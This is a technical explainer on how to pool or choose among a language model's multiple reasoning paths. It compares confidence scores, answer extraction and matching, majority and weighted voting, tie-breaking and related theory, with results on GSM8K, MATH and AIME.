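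AUROC depends greatly on whether the two paths being compared answer the same question. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, illustrate this with two questions of ten paths each. Nine paths are right on the easy question and one is right on the hard question. If every path for the easy question scores 1 and every path for the hard one scores 0, the AUROC over all 20 paths is 0.9. Within each question it is 0.5, so the score is useless for choosing a path.

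Zhou and colleagues then measured both values for five reasoning models, including Qwen3 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, on AIME and GPQA Diamond. They averaged each score over the whole path. Within questions, the shortened version of self-certainty had an AUROC of 0.615, compared with 0.528 for the log-probability of the most likely token, a close relative of the length-normalised score. The best-performing score, the gap between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely, also averaged 0.615, ranging from 0.529 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.674 for Qwen3-8B.

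When Zhou and colleagues instead combined all pairs of correct and wrong paths, the AUROC of this gap was 0.799. About 99% of those pairs came from different questions, so the higher figure mostly reflects the models' greater confidence on easy questions. Reporting only a combined figure can make a score look far more useful for choosing a path than it is.

Restricting the gap to the tokens of the final answer raised the average within questions to 0.633. This score uses the same part of the text as the answer margin, but it doesn't compare the top token with the second. The small improvement suggests that the answer tokens carry limited information in these models, probably because a reasoning model has usually stated its answer before it writes the final line. The last tokens then repeat a number already in the text, which is easy to predict whether it is right or wrong.

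Average confidence over a whole path also reflects factors unrelated to correctness. Zhou and colleagues found that models were more certain about digits, symbols and punctuation than about words, and about the later pieces of a word than about its first piece. A path can therefore score higher just because it contains more equations.

Response length can also affect confidence scores. Kang and colleagues found that self-certainty hardly changed with length, whereas the other measures they tested favored longer responses. Mallappa got different results with a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which wrote 16 paths for each of 300 GSM8K problems. Average token confidence separated correct from incorrect paths within problems with an AUROC of 0.595, while preferring the shorter path reached 0.636. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, average confidence did not predict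 correctness, and a score based on the least confident stretch of each path did no better.

How well confidence separates right from wrong paths also depends on the task and the size of the model. Liu and colleagues tested it on ReClor, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning with tempting wrong options. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, confidence separated the paths only slightly better than chance, even when they trained a small neural network to find patterns in it. It separated them much more clearly for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness for length-normalised log-probability in small models. The average scores of right and wrong answers differed by about 0.05, or a 5% difference in the typical probability of a token, and the two groups overlapped heavily.

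A score that works for one model may not work for another, so users have to check it again for each new model. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* describes cases in which changing a model's training reversed the link between confidence and correctness. Different scores also assign high confidence to different mistakes. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the wrong answers that received the highest confidence from a score based on token probabilities included many from AIME, while those from a score based on repeated sampling came mainly from a test of legal questions.

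Even a weak measure of confidence can do better than picking one path at random. Kang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, on medium-difficulty problems from MATH. Choosing the most self-certain of 64 paths raised accuracy from 81.4% to 84.1% in a single run. That is a modest gain for generating 64 solutions, and drawing more paths also raises the chance of choosing one that scored high by luck.

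### Training a model on its own answer margin

Choosing the best of ten paths takes about ten times as much computation as writing one. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) tried to limit this extra computation to training. They had a model write ten paths for each training question, using Wang and Zhou's method of branching at the first token, and ranked the paths by answer margin. They then trained a second model to predict these rankings and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. The process needed no human ratings or correct answers, and the trained model wrote one greedy path per question.

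On GSM8K, this training raised accuracy from 53.7% to 58.6% for a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Choosing the highest-margin path out of ten without the training gave about the same accuracy. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, improved from 85.6% to 88.1%, compared with 89.2% for choosing the highest-margin path out of ten. The gains were less consistent on MultiArith, where the Qwen model fell from 79.4% to 78.1%. A simpler variant that trained directly on the ranked pairs of paths lowered the accuracy of both models on both tests.

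Rewarding a model for high margins could also make it more confident in its mistakes. In one example from van Niekerk and colleagues, the model's confidence in a wrong answer instead fell from 0.993 to 0.712. Across GSM8K, however, the average gap between confidence and accuracy hardly changed, going from 42.9 to 41.9 percentage points for the Qwen model and from 12.2 to 12.5 for Gemma.

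## Matching the answers and adding up their support

Pooling requires comparing answers across paths, whereas returning the most confident path does not. A program that pools extracts the final answer from each path, normalises it to a standard form, groups equal answers, totals the support for each group and breaks any tie. Mistakes in extracting, normalising or grouping the answers can change which one is selected, even when most of the paths are right.

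### Finding the answer in the text

Wang and colleagues ended every worked example in their prompts with "The answer is" and the answer. The models mostly copied this pattern, which made their answers easy to extract. The program took the first number after the phrase on arithmetic questions and all the text after it on commonsense questions.

Without such a prompt, programs usually take the last number in the text, or the last option named, such as "even" or "odd". A vote can go wrong when that isn't the path's real answer. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) includes an example with three responses to a question about how many three-digit numbers of the form "ab5" are divisible by 3. Two responses give the correct answer, 30, and one gives 32, so a vote should return 30. But the first response goes on to restate the rule,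 so its last number is the 3 in "divisible by 3". Taking the last number from each response gives 3, 32 and 30, a three-way tie. A program that settles ties in favor of the earliest response would return 3.

The other common method, adding "So the answer is" to the path, can fail too. Wang and Zhou searched the original path for the text the model generated after this phrase, and sometimes didn't find it because the model had reasoned about the question without stating an answer. On math tasks they dropped these paths, which then didn't count toward any answer. On most other tasks they kept the path and computed the answer margin from the generated text.

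In a weighted sum, a single path that ends in "We don't know" with a margin of 0.95 would outweigh several answers with small margins, and the system would return no usable answer. Comparing only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" avoids this, because every path then supports one or the other. Wang and Zhou also discarded empty responses and those that reached the length limit, since these were usually unfinished and repetitive.

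The choice of extraction method can greatly affect accuracy. Luo and colleagues ran Wang and Zhou's method with both, and switching from the last number to the added phrase often lowered accuracy on GSM8K and MultiArith almost to the level of greedy decoding. It also lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 points on Sports Understanding, where models judge whether sentences about athletes are plausible. One likely reason is that a model can easily predict a number it has just written. After "60. So the answer is", the continuation "60" gets a high margin even if the model had guessed, so the margin no longer distinguishes the paths that contain reasoning.

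The wording of the added phrase matters much less. Luo and colleagues' method, which uses the phrase throughout, scored 54.6 on the SQuAD reading test with "So the answer is" and 54.3 with "Final answer:".

### Deciding when two answers are equal

The paths for the problem about the 16 glasses write the same wrong answer in different ways: "$60.00", "60" and "$60". Normalisation removes currency signs, commas, units and unneeded zeros so that these count as one answer. Other answers, such as "1/2" and "0.5", share no digits and have to be compared by their numerical value.

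Programs that grade a model's answers against an answer key have the same problem, and researchers have tested those programs more thoroughly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of such graders, describes an audit that rewrote correct answers in mathematically equivalent forms. The graders accepted 53.8% to 95.2% of these rewrites, depending on the configuration. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on formats the grader was supposed to handle. The survey also reports that the method of extracting answers can by itself shift scores on the MATH test by up to 10 points.

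A more tolerant program can make the opposite mistake and treat different answers as equal. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes one that first compares the text, then compares the numbers with a tolerance of one part in ten thousand, and finally uses algebra software. With that tolerance, 10,000 and 10,001 match.

In a vote, a program that is too strict about which answers match splits the support for an answer written in different ways. Suppose five paths answer 0.5, 1/2, 50%, 2 and 2. Three of them agree on one half, but a program that compares only the text counts these as three answers with one vote each, so the answer 2 wins with two votes. A program that is too tolerant merges different answers, so a wrong answer can gain votes from paths that disagree with it. Neither problem is common on a test like AIME, where every answer is a whole number below 1,000.

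### Grouping answers written as free text

Exact matching fails on questions with open-ended answers. Luo and colleagues give the example of a question about what Woodrow Wilson, George W. Bush and James Monroe have in common. One path leads to the answer that they all served as presidents of the United States, and another to the answer that each occupied the White House as U.S. president. The two answers mean the same thing but are worded differently, so an exact-match vote would count them separately.

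GCoT-decoding groups answers using a sentence embedding model, a small neural network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, called a vector. Sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors' directions match. It is 1 when the directions are the same and about 0 when the sentences are unrelated.

The program goes through the answers in order. The first answer starts a group and becomes its representative. Each later answer joins the first group whose representative has a similarity of at least 0.8 to it. If there is no such group, the answer starts a new one and becomes its representative. The program then adds up the confidence scores in each group and returns the representative of the group with the largest total.

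Each confidence score is the answer margin after "So the answer is", multiplied by a factor for the length of the reasoning. The factor is log(1 + the number of reasoning tokens), divided by the same quantity for the longest path. If the longest path has 200 reasoning tokens, a path with 20 has its margin multiplied by about 0.57. This gives less weight to answers with little or no reasoning.

In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, the model must name the category that the Austro-Italian War, the Jacobite Rebellion and the Franco-Spanish War belong to. Of the five paths they print, three answer "diplomatic initiatives" in nearly the same words, with scores of 0.22, 0.18 and 0.09. One answers "international treaty formation" with 0.14, and one gives the correct answer, "historical wars", with 0.81. A vote would return "diplomatic initiatives", but the weighted sum for that answer is only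 0.49, so "historical wars" wins.

In their tests with Gemma-7B, returning the single highest-scoring path gave 15.3% on GSM8K and 41.9 on SQuAD, while grouping and summing gave 21.8% and 54.6. Grouping added 0.2 seconds per question. Asking a language model to combine the answers instead gave slightly better scores, 22.1% and 55.8, but took 8.3 seconds. The exact threshold was not critical, as thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 gave 20.5% and 21.0% on GSM8K.

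Which answer was returned from the winning group mattered more. On SQuAD, returning the first answer scored 54.6, returning the one at the group's center scored 47.8, and returning the most confident one scored 48.2. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which checks whether the exact words of the reference answer appear in the response. But a gap of six points would be surprising if the groups contained only equivalent answers, so some groups probably mixed right and wrong answers.

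*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes a limitation of grouping answers by similarity, which is that two sentences can be similar without meaning the same thing. "Cage was born in an odd year" and "Cage was born in an even year" differ by one word, so an embedding model may well place them above the threshold. If the first path ends in "odd" and the next two end in "even", a program that merges all three and returns the first will answer "odd" despite the majority for "even".

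A stricter approach is to match two answers only if each implies the other. *HEDGE* (2025), a paper on detecting errors in answers about images, describes a version that also checks for contradictions, so that opposite answers are not matched. Testing for implication takes more computation than embedding the answers. Ten answers form 45 pairs, which take 90 comparisons to check in both directions, whereas embedding them takes only ten runs of a small model.

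Checking for implication still produces errors. *Anchor and Check* (2026), a study of when to trust a model's answers, examined 200 pairs merged this way and found that 8% clearly should not have been. On two sets of factual questions, replacing exact matching with this method also made agreement a slightly worse guide to which answers were correct, lowering the AUROC by 1.1 to 2.6 points. So recognising more paraphrases doesn't guarantee a better result when the answers are short.

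The grouping also depends on which part of the text the program compares. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) recommends grouping by the final answer where there is one, because two correct solutions can reach the same result through different steps, and comparing the steps would separate them. A question that calls for an explanation may have no separate answer to extract, and in that case the program has to compare whole responses. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) does this and sets the number of groups automatically from how the embeddings cluster.

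### Asking a model to find the consensus

Universal Self-Consistency, a method from Chen and colleagues, puts all the responses into one prompt and asks the model to select the most consistent one "based on majority consensus". The model replies with the number of a response, and the system returns that response without extracting or grouping answers.

This works even when no two answers are the same. In one example, each response was a different list of names, and the model chose the list whose names appeared most often in the other responses. A vote on whole answers could not have singled out that list, because every list would have received one vote.

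On math problems, the method did about as well as an ordinary vote over the same eight responses:

| Model and test | Greedy decoding | Majority vote | Universal Self-Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L, GSM8K | 85.7% | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| PaLM 2-L, MATH | 30.8% | 37.9% | 37.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 73.4% | 78.5% | 77.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MATH | 33.2% | 38.0% | 38.1% |

It also improved free-text answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A trained grading model rated 67.7% of PaLM 2-L's selected answers as truthful, compared with 62.1% for greedy decoding. Shuffling the responses barely changed the results.

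The method became less accurate on GSM8K when Chen and colleagues increased the number of responses from 8 to 16, which they attribute to the longer prompt and the model's imperfect counting. It also provides no agreement share, because the model picks an answer without reporting how many responses support it.

Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, measured how often Universal Self-Consistency selects an answer from the largest group, using ten responses per question. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, it did so on 72.2% of questions, not much more than the 64.2% for picking a response at random. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, the figure was 91.1%. A smaller model may therefore be poor at identifying the most common answer. However, a choice outside the largest group isn't always a mistake, because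 the model sometimes selects a correct answer when the most common one is wrong.

Oh and Lee's method, Latent Self-Consistency, has the model produce an embedding of each response. It adds six special tokens to the end of the response and averages the model's internal representations of them to get the embedding. Training adjusts only these six tokens, so that responses with the same final answer get similar embeddings and those with different answers get dissimilar ones.

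There are no explicit groups. If S_ij is the cosine similarity between responses i and j, and there are N responses, then response i gets the score

score(i) = (1/(N − 1)) × the sum over all other responses j of e^(S_ij/0.5)

The system returns the response with the highest score. The exponential gives extra weight to close matches, so a response with several near-duplicates scores better than one moderately similar to all the others.

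This method selected a majority answer on 94.3% of MATH questions with the smaller Llama model. Its accuracy averaged 72.3% over six tests with short answers, compared with 72.2% for an ordinary vote and 67.7% for Universal Self-Consistency. It added less than 1% to the running time because it reused the computation from writing the responses, while Universal Self-Consistency added 7% to 18%.

Accuracy depends on how the embeddings are trained. When Oh and Lee replaced them with those of a general-purpose sentence model, accuracy on MATH fell from 52.6% to 43.9%. Training the sentence model the same way as the original embeddings raised it to 50.4%. A general-purpose model can recognise that two passages are about the same problem, but this is weak evidence that they reach the same number.

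### Counting, adding and averaging

Once the answers are in groups, the program needs a number for the support behind each one. Let a_i be the answer of path i and c_i its confidence score. For each answer a:

votes(a) = the number of paths with a_i = a

sum(a) = the sum of c_i over the paths with a_i = a

average(a) = sum(a) / votes(a)

Each rule returns the answer with the highest value. The most-confident-path rule does too, if the value is the largest c_i in the group. The score c_i can be any of the confidence measures, such as the answer margin or the probability of the whole text.

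The problem about the 16 glasses shows how the rules can disagree. Wang and Zhou print five of the ten paths. Four answer 60, with margins of 0.029, 0.058, 0.058 and 0.032, and one answers 64, with a margin of 0.994. On these five paths, the results are:

| Rule | Support for 60 | Support for 64 | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 4 | 1 | 60 (wrong) |
| Highest margin | 0.058 | 0.994 | 64 (right) |
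| Weighted sum | 0.177 | 0.994 | 64 (right) |
| Weighted average | 0.044 | 0.994 | 64 (right) |

The other five paths could overturn the weighted sum only if they added more than 0.817 to the support for 60, or over 0.16 each on average. That average is nearly three times the highest margin among the printed paths that answer 60. Wang and Zhou confirm that 60 was the most common answer, so a vote over all ten paths would also have been wrong.

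The rules disagree in a different way on the baker's problem from the opening section, where the vote gave the correct answer, 14, and the most confident path gave 19. The weighted sum also gives 14, with 1.55 against 0.95 for 19. The weighted average gives 19, because 14 averages only 0.775. If the weights are instead the probabilities of the whole texts, the weighted sum gives 38, because the short path with no working has more weight than the other three combined.

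The weighted sum lies between the other two main rules. If all the weights are equal, it gives the same result as a majority vote. If one path has more weight than all the others together, it returns that path's answer, as the most-confident-path rule would. So how much the weighted sum differs from a vote depends on how widely the scores vary.

### Five ways to pool the same model's answers

Wang and colleagues compared these formulas on PaLM-540B in 2022. Their weights were the probability of each path's whole text, either raw or normalised for length, meaning the typical probability per token. The table shows accuracy in percent. SVAMP is another set of school word problems.

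| Rule | GSM8K | MultiArith | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, one path | 56.5 | 94.7 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| Majority vote | 74.4 | 99.3 | 86.6 | 80.7 |
| Weighted sum, length-normalised | 74.1 | 99.3 | 86.8 | 80.7 |
| Weighted sum, raw | 59.9 | 92.2 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Weighted average, raw | 56.3 | 90.5 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| Weighted average, length-normalised | 22.1 | 59.7 | 40.5 | 52.1 |

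The length-normalised sum almost exactly matches the vote because the model gave its paths nearly equal normalised probabilities. If every weight lies between 0.85 and 0.90, a group of 20 paths totals at least 17.0 and a group of 18 at most 16.2, so the larger group wins. The weights can change the result only when two groups are almost the same size.

Raw probabilities greatly magnify the same small differences. If two paths are each 100 tokens long, one with a typical probability of 0.90 per token is about 300 times as probable as one with 0.85. Short paths gain a similar advantage. One path can easily outweigh the rest, and the sum then returns that path's answer, losing most of the benefit of drawing many paths. This explains why the raw sum is only 3.4 points better than greedy decoding on GSM8K and worse on the other three tests.

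Averaging removes the number of paths from the calculation. If 30 paths reach one answer and a single path reaches another, only the average weight of each answer's paths counts. With length-normalised probabilities, those averages are nearly the same, so tiny differences decide the winner. Rare answers may even have an advantage, because the average of a large group stays close to the overall average, while a single path can lie well above it. The more one-path answers a question has, the more likely it is that one of them scores high by chance. Accuracy on GSM8K with averaging is 22.1%, less than half that of one greedy path.

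The raw average does much better, at 56.3%, because one path often has so much of its group's total probability that dividing by the group's size doesn't change which answer ranks first. For example, a raw probability 300 times larger than the others is still the largest after it is divided by 30.

These results show only that the probability of the whole text was a poor weight for this model, not that weighting is useless. Answer margins vary far more between paths, as in the example of the 16 glasses, so they can change the outcome of a vote without making it depend on the length of the text. Later methods also discard low-scoring paths or learn the weights from data.

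### Breaking ties

Two answers sometimes have equal support. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025) found ties in 4.33% to 5.08% of majority votes. When each path ranked several possible answers instead of naming one, ties fell to between 2.29% and 4.33%. Ties are more common when many answers are possible and the model's paths often reach different ones. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports them in 7.5% of runs on AIME but 0.8% on the multiple-choice test GPQA.

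Many programs break ties by a fixed rule unrelated to the question. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the vote returned the earliest of the tied responses. Other programs sort the answers and take the first, which on AIME can favor small numbers. With only two paths, every disagreement is a tie, so breaking ties in favor of the earlier response always returns the first path's answer.

*Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) discusses three ways to handle a tied vote: drawing more answers until one leads, choosing among the tied answers at random, and reporting that there is no consensus. Drawing more answers takes more computation, with no fixed limit on how many will be needed. A program with access to confidence scores can also use them only to break ties, returning the tied answer with the largest weighted sum. Weighted sums seldom tie, since two totals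 would have to match to the last decimal place.

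## Why agreement can beat the highest score

A majority vote ignores confidence scores, yet no weighted rule clearly beat it in the 2022 comparison on PaLM-540B. Four arguments help explain why counting answers can work better than picking the highest-scoring path. Each depends on assumptions about the paths or their scores, and the last also shows when a single confident path is the better choice.

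### The most probable path and the most probable answer

Suppose one path has a probability of 0.20 and leads to answer A. Four other paths have a probability of 0.15 each, and all lead to answer B. Many rare paths with other answers share the remaining 0.20. The most probable path gives A, but a randomly drawn path ends in B 60% of the time and in A only 20%.

The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that lead to it. Nobody can list every path, but sampling provides an estimate because each path appears in proportion to its probability. In ten draws, B gets six votes on average and A gets two. Wang and colleagues describe their vote as an estimate of this sum. They expected voting to help because a hard problem often has several routes to its one correct answer, while mistaken solutions are less likely to reach the same answer as each other.

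Researchers in machine translation had already found that the most probable output can be a poor one. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, drew 1,000 translations of each sentence from models that translated between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. On the test sentences, the 1,000 samples covered at most 9.1% of the probability on average, and less than 1% for Nepali and Sinhala. Earlier work had shown that the most probable translation often contains no words. When an empty translation appeared among the 1,000 samples, it usually appeared only once.

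Eikema and Aziz recommended an older method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, which returns the candidate most similar to the other samples. If there are S samples and u(y, h) measures how similar candidate h is to sample y, then

score(h) = (1/S) × the sum of u(y, h) over all samples y

An empty translation resembles almost nothing else in the set, so it scores badly. What the method searches for depends on u. If u is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, the method searches for the most probable text. If u is 1 whenever two paths end in the same answer, an answer's score is the share of paths that reach it, and the method is a majority vote.

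The translation results support this approach only in part. Eikema and Aziz used 30 samples and scored translations with METEOR, an automatic measure of closeness to a human translation. On the test sentences, minimum Bayes risk decoding scored higher on average than beam search for Nepali and Sinhala (26.0 compared with 24.3) but lower for German (34.4 compared with 37.1). Beam search may avoid the worst of the most probable translations because it finds only a fairly probable one. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) accepts that researchers should judge a model by its whole distribution of outputs, but examines whether methods that search for the most probable output can still be useful.

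The argument also counts only against choosing a path by the probability of its text, not against using the answer margin, which is a different quantity. Even the most probable answer may be wrong.

### What happens to a top score as paths are added

Any confidence score is sometimes high for a wrong path, and a rule that returns the highest-scoring path is especially vulnerable to such errors. Suppose that 2% of a model's paths are wrong but score higher than any correct path. One such path is enough to decide the result, and the probability of getting at least one is 18% with ten paths (1 − 0.98^10) and 87% with a hundred. In a vote among a hundred paths, these paths would account for only about two votes.

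The calculation assumes that no correct path can score as high as the misleading ones. If another 20% of the paths are correct and reach the same top scores, only one in eleven of the top-scoring paths is wrong. The error rate then levels off at about 9% as the model writes more paths.

The result therefore depends on the share of correct paths among the very highest scores, which can differ greatly from what the averages suggest. Suppose that half of the paths are correct, that each group's scores follow a bell curve, and that correct paths average 1 and wrong paths 0. If both groups have a standard deviation of 1, a path that scores 2 is correct 82% of the time and a path that scores 4 is correct 97% of the time. Drawing more paths produces higher top scores, so choosing the highest-scoring path becomes more accurate. If the wrong paths instead have a standard deviation of 2, those percentages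 fall to 67% and 14%, and drawing more paths eventually makes the choice less accurate.

Whether a vote beats the highest-scored path can depend on how the paths are scored. In *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored the same paths with several process reward models, which are trained to grade the steps of a solution. For a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, a vote over 32 paths was right on 54.1% of MATH questions. Returning the top-scored path gave 45.0% with one grader and 62.5% with another. Because the graders are separate models, the figures provide little evidence about a model's confidence in its own paths.

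### Counting independent votes

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each path is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote among five paths is right when at least three of them are, which happens 68% of the time (34.6% for exactly three, 25.9% for four and 7.8% for five). With 11 paths the vote is right 75% of the time, and with 101 paths, 98%. This result is known as Condorcet's jury theorem, after the French mathematician who published it in 1785. The theorem also implies that if each path is right only 40% of the time, adding paths makes the vote worse.

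With more than two possible answers, the correct one wins if more paths reach it than any other answer, even if those paths are not a majority. If no two wrong paths agree, two correct paths are enough. The table shows how often the correct answer wins outright.

| Paths | Each right 60%, one wrong answer | Each right 40%, one wrong answer | Each right 40%, wrong paths never agree |
|---|---|---|---|
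| 1 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 66% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 97% |

The paths in the last two columns are equally accurate and differ only in how widely their wrong answers are scattered. Real models fall between these two cases because some of their wrong paths agree.

Paths that a model samples separately for one question are independent draws, but the theorem needs the 60% to hold for that question, not just on average over a test. Suppose a model is right on 90% of its paths for half of the questions and on 30% for the other half, again with two possible answers. A single path is right 60% of the time overall. A vote among 11 paths raises accuracy to almost 100% on the first half but lowers it to 8% on the second, so overall accuracy falls from 60% to 54%.

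### How many votes a confident path is worth

A vote gives every path the same weight, which wastes information if some paths are more reliable than others. Suppose that the confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that paths with a score of 0.95 are right 95% of the time. If there are two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and the paths are independent, the best weight for a path with score p is its log-odds:

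weight = log(p / (1 − p))

The formula follows from how evidence combines. A path that is right 75% of the time gives its answer odds of 3 to 1, and three such paths that agree give it odds of 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1. Taking natural logarithms turns this product into a sum, to which each path adds ln 3, or about 1.10.

Three agreeing paths at 0.75 therefore have a total weight of 3.30, which is more than the 2.94 of one path at 0.95. If the single path gives a different answer, the three paths are right 59% of the time. Two agreeing paths at 0.75 have a total weight of only 2.20, so the single path's answer is the better choice, and it is right 68% of the time. The most-confident-path rule would choose that answer, but a majority vote would choose the pair's answer, as would a vote weighted by the scores themselves (1.50 to 0.95).

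Log-odds rise steeply as the probability approaches 1. A path at 0.999 has a weight of 6.91 and outweighs six paths at 0.75 combined. A path at 0.5 has no weight, and one below 0.5 has a negative weight, so it counts against its own answer.

Kuang and colleagues derived the best weights for any number of possible answers. Let q be the model's chance of reaching the correct answer to the question, and m the number of possible answers. If wrong paths are equally likely to reach any of the wrong answers, then

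weight = log(probability of this score for a correct path / probability of this score for a wrong path) + log(q(m − 1) / (1 − q))

With two possible answers, the terms add up to the log-odds of a calibrated score. The second term grows as mistakes scatter over more answers. For a model that is right on 30% of its paths, this term is −0.85 with two possible answers but 1.46 with eleven. An ordinary vote is the best rule when the scores contain no information about correctness and q is greater than 1/m, because the first term is then zero and every path has the same positive weight.

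In experiments on MATH, Kuang and colleagues calculated weights by taking the log-odds of each grader's score and subtracting a constant, which they chose using 1,000 questions with known answers. Scores below a certain threshold therefore had negative weights. The table shows accuracy in percent with 32 paths, averaged over five models.

| Grader | Top-scored path | Majority vote | Sum of scores | Adjusted log-odds |
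|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 52.7 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 57.6 |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 58.3 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.6 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 61.8 | 57.1 | 60.8 | 63.3 |

Adjusted log-odds did best with all three graders, but with the weakest one they beat the vote by only half a point. A version that estimated both terms of the formula directly did worse on average. It had to estimate q for every question, and with most graders those estimates were off by more than 0.2 on average.

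A model's confidence in its reasoning paths seldom matches how often they are right. If paths with a score of 0.95 are right only 80% of the time, each should have a log-odds weight of 1.39, and two paths at 0.75 together outweigh one of them. Real scores can be much further off, as in the tests by van Niekerk and colleagues. Paths may also misread the question in the same way, in which case three of them provide little more evidence than one.

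### Estimation error and model error

In *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025) try to explain the trade-off between voting and path probability with a single theory. They treat each rule as a way of estimating confidence, which should ideally be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The error is the squared difference between the estimate and this ideal, averaged over repeated draws of n paths. It consists of estimation error, which comes from having only n paths, and model error, which would remain even with unlimited paths.

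For a majority vote, the confidence in an answer is the fraction of paths that reach it. Let p be the answer's true probability under the model, and let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Then

error = p(1 − p)/n + (p − c)²

If the correct answer has a probability of 0.6, the model error is 0.16. The estimation error is 0.024 with ten paths and 0.006 with forty, because quadrupling the number of paths cuts it to a quarter.

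Zhou, Tan and colleagues call the other rule perplexity, although their formula uses the probability of the whole path without correcting for length. The confidence in a path is its probability if the path is among the n draws, and 0 if it is not. If p now stands for the probability of that path,

error = (1 − p)^n × p × (2c − p) + (p − c)²

The factor (1 − p)^n is the chance that the path has not appeared after n draws. Once it appears, the program has its exact probability. For a correct path with a probability of 0.2, the estimation error falls from 0.039 with ten draws to 0.00005 with forty. The model error is 0.64, much larger than the vote's, because one path contains only part of the correct answer's probability.

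The estimation error in this formula is negative for a wrong path. A path that has not appeared gets a confidence of 0, which happens to be the ideal value for a wrong path. This error term therefore does not measure how accurately the program has estimated the path's probability.

An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for Effective and Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2025), includes a small experiment on GSM8K with one to six paths. The results of choosing by path probability settled by three paths, while the results of voting were still changing at six. Voting by matching whole texts instead of answers ended up with the lowest accuracy, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from grouping the paths by answer.

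The exponential speed requires paths with sizeable probabilities. A 100-token solution with a typical probability of 0.9 per token would need more than 20,000 draws to have an even chance of appearing once, so (1 − p)^n barely changes over the first forty draws. Zhou, Tan and colleagues recognise this problem for paths with very low probabilities.

### Adding probabilities and pruning paths

The hybrid method, Reasoning-pruning Perplexity Consistency (RPC), adds up the probabilities of the distinct paths that reach each answer. In the example with answers A and B, once all five main paths have been sampled, these sums give a minimum probability of 0.20 for A and 0.60 for B, while the answers' shares of the vote still vary from run to run.

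In theory, this sum has the same model error as the vote. Suppose that k equally probable paths lead to an answer with a total probability of p, and let α = 1 − p/k. The estimation error is then

α^n × p × (2c − (1 + α^n) × p)

If answer B is correct, α is 0.85. The formula then gives the exponential method an estimation error of 0.15 with ten paths and 0.001 with forty, compared with 0.024 and 0.006 for the vote. The exponential method therefore has a larger error than the vote at first, but a smaller one once there are enough paths.

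Before adding the probabilities, RPC removes some paths. For each question, it fits two overlapping curves, called Weibull distributions, to the path probabilities, one for a low-probability group and one for a high-probability group. It then keeps any path that more likely belongs to the high group or has at least the average probability, so no one has to set a threshold by hand.

The theoretical guarantee for pruning assumes an ideal threshold equal to the probability of the correct answer, which nobody knows in advance. Even this threshold would remove only answers less probable than the correct one, which a vote over enough paths would rank lower anyway. A more probable wrong answer would remain. Ideal pruning could therefore reduce the number of paths a system needs, but it could not correct the result on a question where voting would choose a wrong answer even with unlimited paths.

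Zhou, Tan and colleagues tested RPC on MATH and three harder sets of mathematics problems, including AIME questions from 1983 to 2024. InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B, an open mathematics model, generated 64 reasoning paths per question on MATH and 128 on the other sets. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, generated 16 per question, and its path probabilities covered only the later part of each output. The table shows accuracy in percent.

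| Test | InternLM: top path | Vote | RPC | DeepSeek: top path | Vote | RPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 47.0 | 50.6 | 52.0 | 81.8 | 82.0 | 82.8 |
| MathOdyssey | 27.4 | 28.3 | 31.6 | 60.0 | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 7.3 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 21.7 | 21.9 | 22.8 |
| AIME | 6.0 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 72.9 | 70.4 | 76.5 |

RPC never did worse than the vote in these tests, but its lead ranged from zero to six points. With the DeepSeekMath-RL-7B model, its lead was at most 0.6 points on each of the four tests. The top path beat the vote on two tests with the reasoning model, so voting does not always have the lower error in practice. On MathOdyssey, a smaller InternLM model scored 16.6% with the top path, 16.4% with RPC and 14.5% with the vote.

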